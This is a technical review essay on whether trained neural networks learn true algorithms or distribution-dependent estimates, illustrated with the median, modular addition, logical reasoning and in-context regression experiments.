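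| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule-priority | rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| rule-priority | label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| label-priority | label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| label-priority | rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Forward chaining works equally well however a problem was generated, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that neither network had learned it. Training on a mixture of both kinds of problem didn't help. A network trained this way reached 95.6% accuracy at depth 6 on new problems from the mixture, but 55.2% after a slight change to the label-priority method that allowed more alternative proofs.

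They traced part of the failure to the number of rules. Adding a rule never invalidates a proof, so a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. The correct answer was "true" for 49.9% of rule-priority problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model can therefore predict the answer from the number of rules without reasoning, much as it can predict the median from the count of elements above 0.5 without sorting.

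To test whether the network used this cue, Zhang and colleagues selected rule-priority problems so that half the answers were "true" at every number of rules up to 80. The network trained on the original problems scored 88.3% at depth 6 on this balanced selection, down from 95.5%. A new network trained on balanced problems scored 68.1% on label-priority problems at depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the original network. The original network had therefore relied on the cue, but removing the cue from the training data only partly fixed the failure.

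Other cues remained, and removing several at once soon becomes impractical. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers were "true". The share rose to 97.5% among those whose average rule length also fell within a narrow range, and to 99.1% among those that also had exactly 58 rules. To balance the answers in these three groups, the experimenters would have had to generate at least 5.5, 20 and 56 times as many problems, respectively.

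BERT is an old and small model, so its scores are weak evidence of what current language models can do. The study is still useful here because training produced a solution that depended on the distribution, even though suitable weights existed and the training problems covered the whole domain. But the network trained on rule-priority problems was also right on 99.3% of label-priority problems at depth 2, so what it learned generalized well to easy problems outside its training distribution, though it did poorly on hard ones.

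### Recent experiments with transformers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 draw similar conclusions about numerical tasks. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that transformers learn to solve least-squares problems by a known algorithm such as gradient descent. In these problems, the task is to find the list x for which Ax = b, given a table of numbers A and a list of results b. Gradient descent starts from a guess for x and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error. The network receives each new problem as input and must solve it without changing its weights.

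Liu and colleagues required two properties that gradient descent has: accuracy limited only by the computer's arithmetic, and the ability to work on a wide range of problems. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. If each layer carried out a step of an iterative algorithm, adding layers should have kept improving the result. But going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference. The mean squared error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁸, almost a million times higher than gradient descent achieves with the same 32-bit arithmetic.

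They also trained a 12-layer transformer and tested it on problems with the same kind of table A but a different scale of values. When they made the values ten times larger, its mean squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, whereas an error that grew in proportion to the values would have increased it only a hundredfold. Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps kept about the same precision. They concluded that the transformers were not learning "proper algorithms" in the sense of numerical analysis.

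The architecture partly explains the imprecision. Liu and colleagues proved that a single layer of standard self-attention cannot square a number exactly, and gradient descent requires accurate multiplication. They also trained two architectures that can multiply exactly to carry out individual steps of gradient descent. When applied repeatedly, these networks reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹³. The result supports the first view for networks that learn only from final answers, as the median networks did, but leaves open the possibility that networks can learn an algorithm's steps when trained on them directly.

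*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes another study in which transformers trained on least squares failed when the distribution of problems changed. Their behaviour correlated with statistical patterns in the training data, which suggests memorisation rather than a learned algorithm. The paper adds that this does not directly contradict proofs that transformers can be close to optimal when training matches the target tasks, because the two lines of work study different functions and use different definitions of implementing an algorithm.

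*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) tested a transformer on a statistical decision. The best rule for such a decision uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In training, the data contained an irrelevant shift of magnitude 3. When the experimenters increased it to 9, accuracy fell from about 78% to about 64%. The correlation between the network's outputs and the true likelihood ratio also fell, from about 0.86 to about 0.57, which suggests that the accuracy drop was not just due to harder problems. The paper concludes that the network imitates the best rule near its training data and relies on heuristics that get worse further away.

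Other recent papers limit this conclusion to certain kinds of training data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a task in which a transformer can either look up information earlier in a sequence or use a shortcut based on position. The shortcut works on every training sequence, because two lengths within each one always match, but fails on test sequences where they differ. The paper proves that the trained transformer avoids the shortcut if the training data are diverse enough. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites growing evidence that language models rely on shortcuts, but argues that transformers do learn algorithms, though "only with the right data", as its full title says. If these results carry over to other tasks, a network that learns an estimate from one training distribution could learn an algorithm from another.

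### What would refute this view

The tests used to support this view also indicate what would refute it. Zhang and colleagues expected that a network that had learned to reason would solve problems generated by any method. Liu and colleagues wanted accuracy close to the limit of arithmetic precision on problems of any scale. For the median, comparable evidence would be a network trained on uniform sets that is just as accurate on very different sets, such as 500 numbers between 0.8 and 1, or 200 numbers near 0 and 300 near 1.

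A second test would compare a network trained on uniform sets with one trained on Gaussian sets. If both had learned a procedure for the median, their outputs would match on any set within the range where the procedure is supposed to work. If both relied on the mean, the first would multiply the mean's distance from the centre by 1.5 and the second by 1, so their outputs would differ even on fairly ordinary sets.

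Low error on the training distribution would not refute this view, even if the architecture has been proven able to represent an exact procedure. In the logic experiments, BERT met both conditions but still failed on problems generated in a different way.

An experiment with ciphers comes closer to refuting this view. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) trained a transformer on English text encrypted with a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. The network saw pairs of encrypted and original letters and had to infer the substitutions. When the experimenters replaced the English text with random letters, which removed the regularities of English, the network's accuracy stayed very close to that of known methods for breaking the cipher. They concluded that it had learned a general algorithm for this kind of cipher.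 However, it needed more examples to reach the same accuracy on random letters as on English, so part of its performance still depended on the distribution of its training text.

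## Second view: networks can acquire an algorithm

On this view, training can produce a procedure that is accurate for every input in some domain, as long as the network can carry out its steps. The clearest cases come from arithmetic, where researchers have tested trained networks on all possible inputs and worked out what their individual parts compute. The evidence for the median is weaker, but one change to the network's design lowered the error so much that the researchers who introduced it suspected the network had learned an exact method.

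### Finding the median by minimising a sum

Bartunov, Fuchs and Lillicrap (2022), in *Equilibrium Aggregation*, replaced the sum in Deep Sets with a minimisation. Their network summarises a set X by the value y that minimises

Σ F(x, y), where the sum runs over all x in X.

F takes one element x and one candidate summary y, and measures how badly they fit together. If F = (x − y)², the y that best fits the whole set is the mean. If F = |x − y|, it is the median. In Equilibrium Aggregation, F is itself a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

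Take the set {0.08, 0.31, 0.46, 0.52, 0.77} and F = |x − y|. The total distance from the elements is 0.90 at y = 0.46, the median. It is 0.93 at the mean, 0.428, and 0.94 at 0.5. If y moves up slightly, it gets further from every element below it and closer to every element above it, by the same amount each. Between 0.31 and 0.46 there are two elements below y and three above, so moving up lowers the total. Between 0.46 and 0.52 there are three below and two above, so moving up raises it. The minimum is therefore at the middle element, whatever distribution the numbers came from. (For even M, every value between the two middle numbers gives the same minimum.)

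The network approaches the minimum by gradient descent, starting at y = 0. With F = |x − y|, each step is proportional to the number of elements above y minus the number below. If the step is 0.05 times this difference, y goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and back to 0.45. After these five steps, y is within 0.01 of the median, but it would keep alternating between 0.45 and 0.50 unless the steps shrank.

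A Deep Sets network can also count elements against thresholds, but training fixes those thresholds. Here the threshold is y, which depends on the set. Unlike the Deep Sets encoder, this network can compare each element with a value derived from the others.

Bartunov and colleagues tested the median on sets of 100 numbers. As in the 2019 experiment, each set came from a uniform, a Gaussian or a Gamma distribution. The Gaussian had mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.4, and the Gamma had shape 0.5 and scale 0.2. The researchers compared Equilibrium Aggregation, with five gradient steps, against summing, as in Deep Sets, and against attention, which takes weighted averages. They also varied the size of the summary. All three networks had roughly the same number of adjustable weights and trained for 10 million steps, compared with 500 in the 2019 experiment.

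The mean squared error of Equilibrium Aggregation was about 10 times lower than that of the other two methods when averaged over five runs, and about 100 times lower in the best run. Since these errors are squared, the typical error was about 3 times smaller across the five runs and about 10 times smaller in the best run. Bartunov and colleagues write that the network "presumably" found |x − y| or a reasonable approximation to it.

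They did not inspect the learned F, and they tested the network only on the three distributions used in training. Its low average error on sets from those distributions does not establish that it learned the algorithm in any of the three senses. F could also have been quite different from |x − y|, because y can have many coordinates and a further network turns it into the output. For instance, their proof that the method can approximate every continuous set function uses an F that makes y equal to the power sums of the elements, the same summary that a Deep Sets network with N = M can use. Their implementation also built F from smooth functions, which cannot exactly reproduce the sharp corner of |x − y| at x = y.

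Even with F = |x − y|, five steps of fixed size can depend on the training distribution. Suppose each step moves y by G − 1/2, where G is the proportion of elements above y. This suits large sets drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Starting from 0, the first step moves y to 0.5, the second gives Bahadur's estimate of the median, and the rest refine it. If the numbers are between 0 and 0.2, the first step still moves y to 0.5. That is above every element, so the second step moves y back to 0. It keeps alternating and ends at 0.5 after the fifth step, although the median is near 0.1. Steps that shrink gradually would get arbitrarily close to the median of any set, but they may need far more than five. The real network also learned a momentum term, which carries over part of each previous step, so it need not fail in exactly this way.

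### Matching the network to the procedure

A large enough Deep Sets network can also approximate the median, so the advantage of Equilibrium Aggregation may come partly from the solutions that training finds. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed a general explanation for such differences, which they call algorithmic alignment. A network learns a task from fewer examples if its parts correspond to simple steps of a procedure that solves the task.

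Formally, suppose a network has n modules, and replacing them with the functions f₁, ..., fₙ would make it compute the target function. Let C(fᵢ) be the number of examples a module needs to learn fᵢ to within an error ε, on all but a fraction δ of inputs from the training distribution. The network is well aligned with the procedure if

n × (the largest C(fᵢ))

is small. One difficult step is enough to make this number large.

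For example, suppose the target is the sum of (x − y)² over all pairs of elements. A graph neural network can apply the same module to every pair, so the module only has to learn (x − y)² once. An ordinary network that reads the elements as one list has to learn it separately for each pair of positions. Xu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of examples each network needs, and the bound for the ordinary network is larger by a factor proportional to the square of the number of elements.

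They tested the idea on sets of 25 imaginary treasures, each with a location, a colour and a value from 0 to 100. The networks had to output the difference between the highest and lowest values. After training on 50,000 sets, an ordinary network gave the right answer for 9% of new sets and Deep Sets for 96%. When they sorted the treasures by value, the ordinary network reached 100%, because it only had to subtract the first value from the last. All the networks fitted their training sets perfectly and differed only on new sets.

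Deep Sets did much worse when the task required comparing elements. It identified the colours of the two treasures furthest apart with 21% accuracy, while graph neural networks exceeded 90%. Xu and colleagues explain why sums of separate encodings are unsuited to comparisons. Suppose f(x) + f(y) were zero exactly when x = y. Setting y = x gives f(x) = 0 for every x, so the sum would be zero for unequal elements too.

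These results are for new sets from the training distribution, so they show statistical learning rather than exact learning. The theorem that links alignment to learning is also limited to the training distribution. It further assumes that the modules are trained one after another and given the correct intermediate results, whereas ordinary training supplies only final answers.

High accuracy also doesn't show which procedure a network uses. Xu and colleagues trained graph neural networks to find the lowest possible cost of a route in a game. The standard Bellman–Ford procedure needs seven rounds of updates for these problems, but networks with four rounds were almost as accurate as those with seven (94% and 95%). They suggest that the four-round networks match a faster variant that searches from both ends of the route, but they did not check whether the networks work this way.

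Alignment may also help outside the training distribution, depending on what the modules have to learn. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) cites evidence that ReLU networks usually extrapolate in straight lines beyond their training data. A module that has to learn a straight-line function is therefore more likely to stay accurate there than one that has to learn to square its input.

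### How a network learned modular addition

The most complete evidence that networks can learn an algorithm comes from modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number P, the modulus. For example, 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock, where P = 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task with P = 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

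There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network started with no information about which numbers are next to each other. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

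Because the tests covered the whole domain, this comes close to learning the algorithm in the first sense, which is giving the correct output on every input. It therefore also comes close in the second sense, which is staying accurate under other distributions. However, the domain is small, and the network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network computes its answers. The method has four steps, shown here for 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock:

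1. The network turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P and k is a whole number called the frequency. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. For k = 1, the number 9 is at 270° and becomes (0, −1), while 5 is at 150° and becomes (−0.87, 0.5).
2. It multiplies these values to add the angles, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine. Here the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and the sine is 0.87, which is the point at 60°, or 2 on the clock.
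3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87.
4. It adds the scores from several frequencies. For k = 5, the answers 1 and 3 score −0.87, so their totals are 0. The correct answer now has a total of 2, and the best wrong answers, 0 and 4, have 1.

One frequency would be enough with perfect precision, but for P = 113 the best wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of their cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores.

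To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, a measure of error that falls as the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%. The account also implies that only ten directions in the hidden layer matter, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them instead raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers (4.73).

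These experiments are evidence that the network learned an algorithm in the third sense, meaning that its internal steps match a named procedure. When the experimenters changed the network's internal values, they saw the effects that the procedure predicts. The match is not perfect, since 79 of the 512 hidden neurons did not closely follow a single frequency. But replacing the other 433 with their predicted formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

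They also tracked how the procedure developed. The network first memorised the training pairs, up to about pass 1,400. The five frequencies then grew in importance until about pass 9,400, while the test results hardly changed. The memorised answers faded only after that, and the test loss fell suddenly. The shift depended on weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights and so favours solutions with small ones. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised.

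In the median experiments, a simple estimate already came close to the right answer, so there was no comparable reason to switch. Modular addition has no equally good shortcut, because knowing only one of the two numbers leaves all 113 answers equally likely, and an answer that is off by one counts as wrong. This difference may explain much of why the two tasks seem to support opposite views.

### Later work on modular addition

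Later studies confirmed the main finding and filled in gaps. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks with 512 ReLU neurons and P = 23. Each neuron settled on a single frequency. One neuron alone gives a noisy signal, but the waves of neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread starting points, so most of their errors cancel when the network adds their outputs. He, Wang and colleagues compared this to a majority vote and proved that the combined output approximates, with some flaws, a function that picks the right answer.

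They also explained where the frequencies come from. During training, several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned grows fastest and suppresses the rest. The random initial weights therefore determine which frequencies a network uses, but networks with different frequencies learn the same method. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) also uses a theory of training to predict that neurons group by frequency. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the same circuit in a model trained on a task that combines several arithmetic operations.

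*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes the procedure more abstractly. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining several groups singles out the right one. The paper examined ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers and concluded that they all work this way. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also argue that the rival solutions reported in earlier studies are versions of one algorithm.

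The more abstract account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose the frequencies are random, and the right answer must have a 90% chance of outscoring every other answer by at least a tenth of the maximum score. According to the paper's formula, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of P = 113 and nine for P = 11,300. The number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as it did in the trained networks that had more than one hidden layer or a learned encoding of the inputs.

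This case is still unusual, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely tracked an algorithm forming during training.

### A proof of exact learning

The modular addition experiments showed what particular networks learned. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that training can teach a network to add and multiply binary numbers exactly, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

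Their training data consist of the rules of addition instead of sums with answers. Each bit position has four rules:

- If the first number has a 1 and the second a 0, write 1.
- If the first has a 0 and the second a 1, write 1.
- If both have a 1, write 0 and carry 1.
- If there is a carry, pass it to the next position.

The network applies all matching rules at once, and a program outside the network feeds the result back in for the next round. For example, suppose the network adds 1 and 3, which are 01 and 11 in binary. In the first round, it writes 0 and a carry in the right-hand position and 1 in the left-hand position. In the second round, the carry moves left. In the third, the left-hand position contains two 1s, so the network writes 0 there and carries 1. The result is 100, which is 4.

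Training a network to add two 10-bit numbers takes only 40 examples, although there are more than a million possible pairs. None of the examples is a complete addition, so the network has to apply the right combination of rules to inputs that match several at once.

The proof relies on a property of extremely wide two-layer networks. As the hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, the network's output after training follows a Gaussian distribution over the random initial weights, with a mean and variance given by a formula. Back de Luca and colleagues encode the rules as vectors at right angles to one another, so that different rules interfere very little. For each output bit, a matching rule raises the mean, while each non-matching rule that would also set that bit lowers it slightly. For addition, the mean has the correct sign as long as fewer than four rules interfere in this way, and at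 most one ever does.

The mean is therefore positive if the bit should be 1, and zero or negative if it should be 0. Individual networks' outputs vary around this mean, so the method averages the outputs of many separately trained networks and rounds each bit to 0 or 1 after every iteration. The number of networks required grows with the square of the number of bits. Rounding also stops small errors from building up over the iterations, but a real-valued output such as a median can't be rounded this way.

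This is exact learning in the first sense, because the guarantee covers every pair of numbers of the given length at once. But the theorem requires infinite width, the special encoding and direct training on the rules. The memory is also fixed, so adding 11-bit numbers requires a larger input and new training. Back de Luca and colleagues trained networks, with 50,000 hidden units, only on the simpler task of rearranging bits. For addition and multiplication, they checked the formula for the mean on random examples.

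They proved the same result for an instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is negative. Programs built from this one instruction can express any computation. A programmer could therefore write a program for the median of a fixed number of values with a fixed number of bits, and the trained networks could run it exactly. But the programmer would have supplied the method for finding the median, and the networks would only have learned to follow instructions.

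### How much did the designer build in?

Supporters of the first view can similarly object that several of these results depend on steps the researchers built in. Back de Luca and colleagues supplied the rules, the encoding and the loop. Equilibrium Aggregation has minimisation built in, and the median is the value that minimises a very simple sum. The ordinary network in the treasure experiment reached 100% only after the experimenters had done the sorting.

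This objection is much weaker for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues used a standard type of transformer with no built-in circles, waves or rules for adding angles. They chose the task and the weight decay, but the network learned the encoding and the steps during training. They also didn't know the method beforehand and had to recover it from the weights.

The objection also assumes that good performance comes mostly from a suitable architecture. *Neural Networks for Temporal Pattern Recognition and Dynamic Arm Gesture Speed Estimation* (Bagladi and Gulyás, 2026) provides evidence on this by comparing 18 architectures on five set tasks and five tasks in which order matters. The comparison used lists of 50 numbers, with 1,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing. The set tasks were to detect whether a list of 0s and 1s contains a 1, to count the 1s, and to compute the variance,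 mean and maximum.

The table shows results for four networks on four of the set tasks. The first row gives the approximate result of always choosing the middle of the range of answers. The columns after detection give the average absolute error.

| Network | What it has built in | Detecting a 1 (accuracy) | Counting | Variance | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant answer | nothing | 50% | 12.7 | 0.063 | 0.250 |
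| Deep Sets | mean, maximum and sum of the encodings | 50% | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| quantile network | 21 evenly spaced points of the sorted list | 100% | 12.5 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| "Transformer" without self-attention | mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of the encodings, among others | 100% | 0.006 | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| GRU | reads the numbers one by one | 100% | 3.4 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

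Two networks failed even though they had the right operation built in. This version of Deep Sets can take the maximum of the encodings, which is enough to detect a 1, but its accuracy was no better than chance. The "Transformer" can compute a standard deviation, which can be squared to get the variance, but it did no better than a constant answer. The GRU, although designed for ordered sequences, tied for the best result on variance. Bagladi and Gulyás conclude that training behaviour matters as much as theoretical design.

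Some of these failures probably result from unsuitable training settings. Every network used the same learning rate and stopped after five passes without improvement. Xu and colleagues instead adjusted the settings until each network fitted its training data, and found that architecture made a large difference. Together, the two studies suggest that a suitable architecture makes a solution easier to learn but does not guarantee that the network will learn it.

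The benchmark did not include the median, and all its test data resembled the training data. Even the error of 0.000 for counting is weak evidence of an algorithm. If order doesn't matter, there are only 51 different lists of fifty 0s and 1s, one for each count from 0 to 50. The 1,000 training examples were spread evenly over these counts, so each count appeared about 20 times and Deep Sets could have memorised all the answers. Tests on larger sets would help distinguish memorised answers from a method of counting.

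## Third view: the difference is one of degree

Every trained network carries out a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and ReLU operations, so even a poor estimate comes from a definite procedure. On the third view, the difference between an estimate and an algorithm lies in how wide a range of inputs the procedure is accurate on. The wider the range, the more the procedure looks like an algorithm.

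Such a range can often be described without mentioning probability. For example, one estimate of the median is the proportion of elements above 0.5. For 500 numbers, its error is at most about 0.01 if the number of elements between 0.5 and the median is within 5 of 500 times the distance from 0.5 to the median. The other elements can be anywhere. Uniform sampling would almost never produce a set of 240 zeros, 240 ones and 20 numbers evenly spaced from 0.502 to 0.540, but the estimate is still accurate for it. The set has 260 elements above 0.5, so the estimate is 0.52, and the median is 0.521. The straight-line formula based on the mean gives 0.501 for the same set, so it is accurate on a different range. Both fail on 500 numbers between 0.8 and 1.

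### A hand-built network for the median

The networks Dutta and colleagues designed by hand are explicit algorithms, but their guarantees hold on average over uniformly distributed inputs. These networks take the numbers as an ordered list and can compare elements with one another, which a Deep Sets encoder can't do.

The simplest of these networks compares every pair of elements, counts how many comparisons each element wins, and outputs the one with the right count. ReLU units can't jump from "smaller" to "larger", so each comparison is reliable only if the two numbers differ by at least some small gap δ. The network gives the exact median of every list whose elements are at least δ apart and at least δ away from 0 and 1. The uniform distribution matters only for calculating how often a list breaks this condition. For a list of M numbers, the probability is at most 3M²δ, which is less than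 one in a million for 500 numbers and δ = 10⁻¹². The drawback is that the layers need 4M² units, or a million for 500 numbers.

Their main construction needs a width that grows only in proportion to M. It has a depth of 46, which means 45 hidden layers and an output layer, and works as follows:

1. Take a sample of about √M elements. In the first round, these are simply the first ones in the list.
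2. Work out which rank the overall median should have in the sample, and pick two sample elements somewhat below and above that rank.
3. Set every element outside these two limits to zero. Count the discarded elements on one side to find the median's rank among the rest.
4. Repeat this until there have been four rounds. The number of remaining elements shrinks from M to roughly M^0.76, M^0.52, M^0.28 and finally M^0.16.
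5. Move the remaining elements into a much shorter list, compare all pairs in it, and output the element with the right rank.

For a list of a million numbers, the first round sorts a sample of 1,000 and takes its 464th and 536th elements as limits. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, the limits are near 0.464 and 0.536, and about 72,000 elements remain between them. If the network has discarded 464,000 elements below the lower limit, the median is now the 36,000th smallest of the remaining elements.

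The fifth step is difficult because the remaining elements are scattered among zeros, and a ReLU network can't pick them out directly. It assigns the positions in the list to about √M bins and adds up the contents of each bin. If 0.49 and 0.52 land in the same bin, their sum, 1.01, replaces both. The network therefore tries many assignments in parallel, counts the non-empty bins in each, and uses the first assignment whose count matches the number of remaining elements. Dutta and colleagues prove that at least one assignment puts each remaining element in its own bin.

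The mean squared error is at most

ε + exp(−M^c), for some constant c > 0.

Larger weights, up to the order of M²/ε, make the first term as small as desired. The second term, which covers the chance that some step fails, shrinks only as M grows, and very slowly. If the sample has z elements and the limits are w ranks from the expected position, the proof bounds the chance of discarding the median in a round by 2exp(−2w²/z). For a million numbers, z = 1,000 and w = 36, so the bound is 0.15, while the actual chance is about 0.02. With the sample sizes and limits used in the proof, the bound falls below one in a million only when the list has at least about 10⁴³ elements. Setting the limits further apart would make discarding the median less likely but would leave more elements to process.

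The proof for the filtering rounds covers any set of distinct numbers, uniform or not, provided that they arrive in random order. For numbers between 0.8 and 1, the network would only need a δ five times smaller to keep the same chance of close pairs. But if a million evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 arrive in ascending order, the first 1,000 are all below about 0.001, and the first round discards the true median, 0.5. This algorithm's accuracy therefore depends on the distribution of its inputs, although changing their order can matter more than changing their range.

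### When a narrow rule is not good enough

When someone has to rely on the answer, a rule tied to one distribution still seems to differ in kind from a rule valid for all inputs. Suppose a program finds the upper quartile of 500 uniform numbers between 0 and 1 by taking the median, keeping the elements above it, and taking the median of those. The first median is taken over a set like those in training, but the second is taken over about 250 numbers between 0.5 and 1, for which the estimate based on a single count gives about 1 instead of 0.75. The estimate works on its training distribution but fails when another program uses it as a part.

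A list of 500 random numbers has about a 10⁻¹¹³⁴ chance of being in ascending order, so the failure of Dutta and colleagues' network on sorted lists hardly affects its average error. But sorted lists are common in practice, and anyone who wanted the network to fail could supply one.

Dutta and colleagues also prove that exact computation is harder than approximation. An exact network of depth k needs a width of at least

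M^(1 + 1/(2^(k−2) − 1)) / 40,

which grows faster than M, whereas their approximate network's width grows only in proportion to M. This result applies only if k is at most log₂ log₂ M, however. At depth 46, that means lists of at least 2 to the power 2⁴⁶ numbers, so the theorem proves a difference in principle but none for any list that could exist. The objection is stronger as a point about reliability than as one about the size of networks.

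Defenders of the third view can answer that exact algorithms have limited domains too. The method based on power sums works for one set size and needs enough numerical precision, and the networks that add binary numbers exactly have a fixed number of bits. But a user can check whether a given input meets these conditions. For the network that compares all pairs, a program can measure the gaps between the elements. It is much harder to check whether an input is similar to the training sets. A scale based only on the range of inputs that a method handles accurately therefore leaves out whether a user can tell when an input is within that range. For the median, a partial remedy is to have a program check any proposed answer by counting the elements on either side.

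### Regression with few and many training tasks

More varied training can widen the range of inputs on which a learned procedure works. The standard example is *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), in which Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list w of 8 numbers. The network receives up to 16 examples, each with a list x and a result y, where y is w·x (the sum of the products of matching entries) plus noise. It then has to predict y for another x. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network must infer w from the examples in its input, without changing its weights.

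The experimenters drew a fixed pool of tasks from a Gaussian distribution and trained only on those, with new examples and noise each time. They then compared the network's predictions with two formulas. If the hidden task always comes from the pool w₁, w₂, ..., the best estimate is a weighted average of the pool's tasks:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / (2σ²)).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments, and the inner sum runs over the examples. A task gets more weight the better it fits them. Raventós and colleagues call this estimator dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. If the hidden task can be any list drawn from the Gaussian distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

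ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the example lists, y contains their results, and I is the identity matrix.

A case with one number per list shows how the formulas differ. Suppose the pool contains only w = 1 and w = −1, the true w is 0.4, and every example is x = 1, y = 0.4. After one example, dMMSE estimates w as 0.92 and ridge regression estimates it as 0.32. After four, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.38, and after a hundred they are 1.00 and 0.40, because dMMSE puts more and more weight on the pool value nearest the true w, while ridge regression is not limited to the pool.

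Ridge regression also depends on a distribution. It is optimal for Gaussian tasks and pulls every estimate towards 0, as the value of 0.32 shows. But this pull fades as examples accumulate, so the formula works for almost any task given enough examples. In this sense, both formulas are distribution-dependent estimates that work for very different ranges of tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the trained network's error matched that of dMMSE. The network was accurate on those tasks and poor on new ones. With 1,024 tasks, it did better than dMMSE on new tasks but not as well as ridge regression. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks.

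The experimenters located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by holding the number of tasks fixed and training longer or with larger batches. Below the threshold, extra training moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression, but above it the predictions moved closer, even though dMMSE would have had a lower error on the training tasks. In the shortest of these runs with 32,768 tasks, the network saw about 3,900 sequences per task. The threshold only about doubled each time the lists doubled in length, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with length.

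These results conflict with the simplest form of the first view, in which training leads to the best estimate for the training distribution and nothing more general. The network learned a more general rule even though this raised its training error. Raventós and colleagues tested whether it had merely blurred the tasks in its pool. They spread each task in dMMSE into a small cloud and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this modified dMMSE.

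### When the general rule wins

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these results as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of two predictors, a memorizing one such as dMMSE and a generalizing one such as ridge regression. After n training steps, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights is

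γ n^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's error is on the training tasks than the generalizing predictor's. K_mem and K_gen are the two predictors' complexities, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated as the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so K_mem grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, n is small and the simpler, generalizing predictor has most of the weight. As n grows, the first term can exceed the second, and the network shifts towards memorizing.

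The three constants α, β and γ must be fitted to the trained networks. Once they are, the formula closely predicts the networks' outputs in linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn. In linear regression it accounted for 97% of the variance on average. The test used sequences from the training tasks, so it is weaker evidence about unusual inputs. Wider networks memorized more, which appears in the fitted formula as a smaller penalty for complexity.

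Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about very long training. In the urn setting, they found that networks drifted slowly towards memorizing even with many tasks, so the threshold may partly reflect training time. They add that the time needed to memorize could approach infinity once the pool of tasks is so large that both predictors give nearly the same outputs. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports a real limit for a related task, in which each symbol of a sequence depends on the one before it. Extrapolating from its experiments, it suggests that a transformer would memorize none of the training tasks if there were more than about 5,000.

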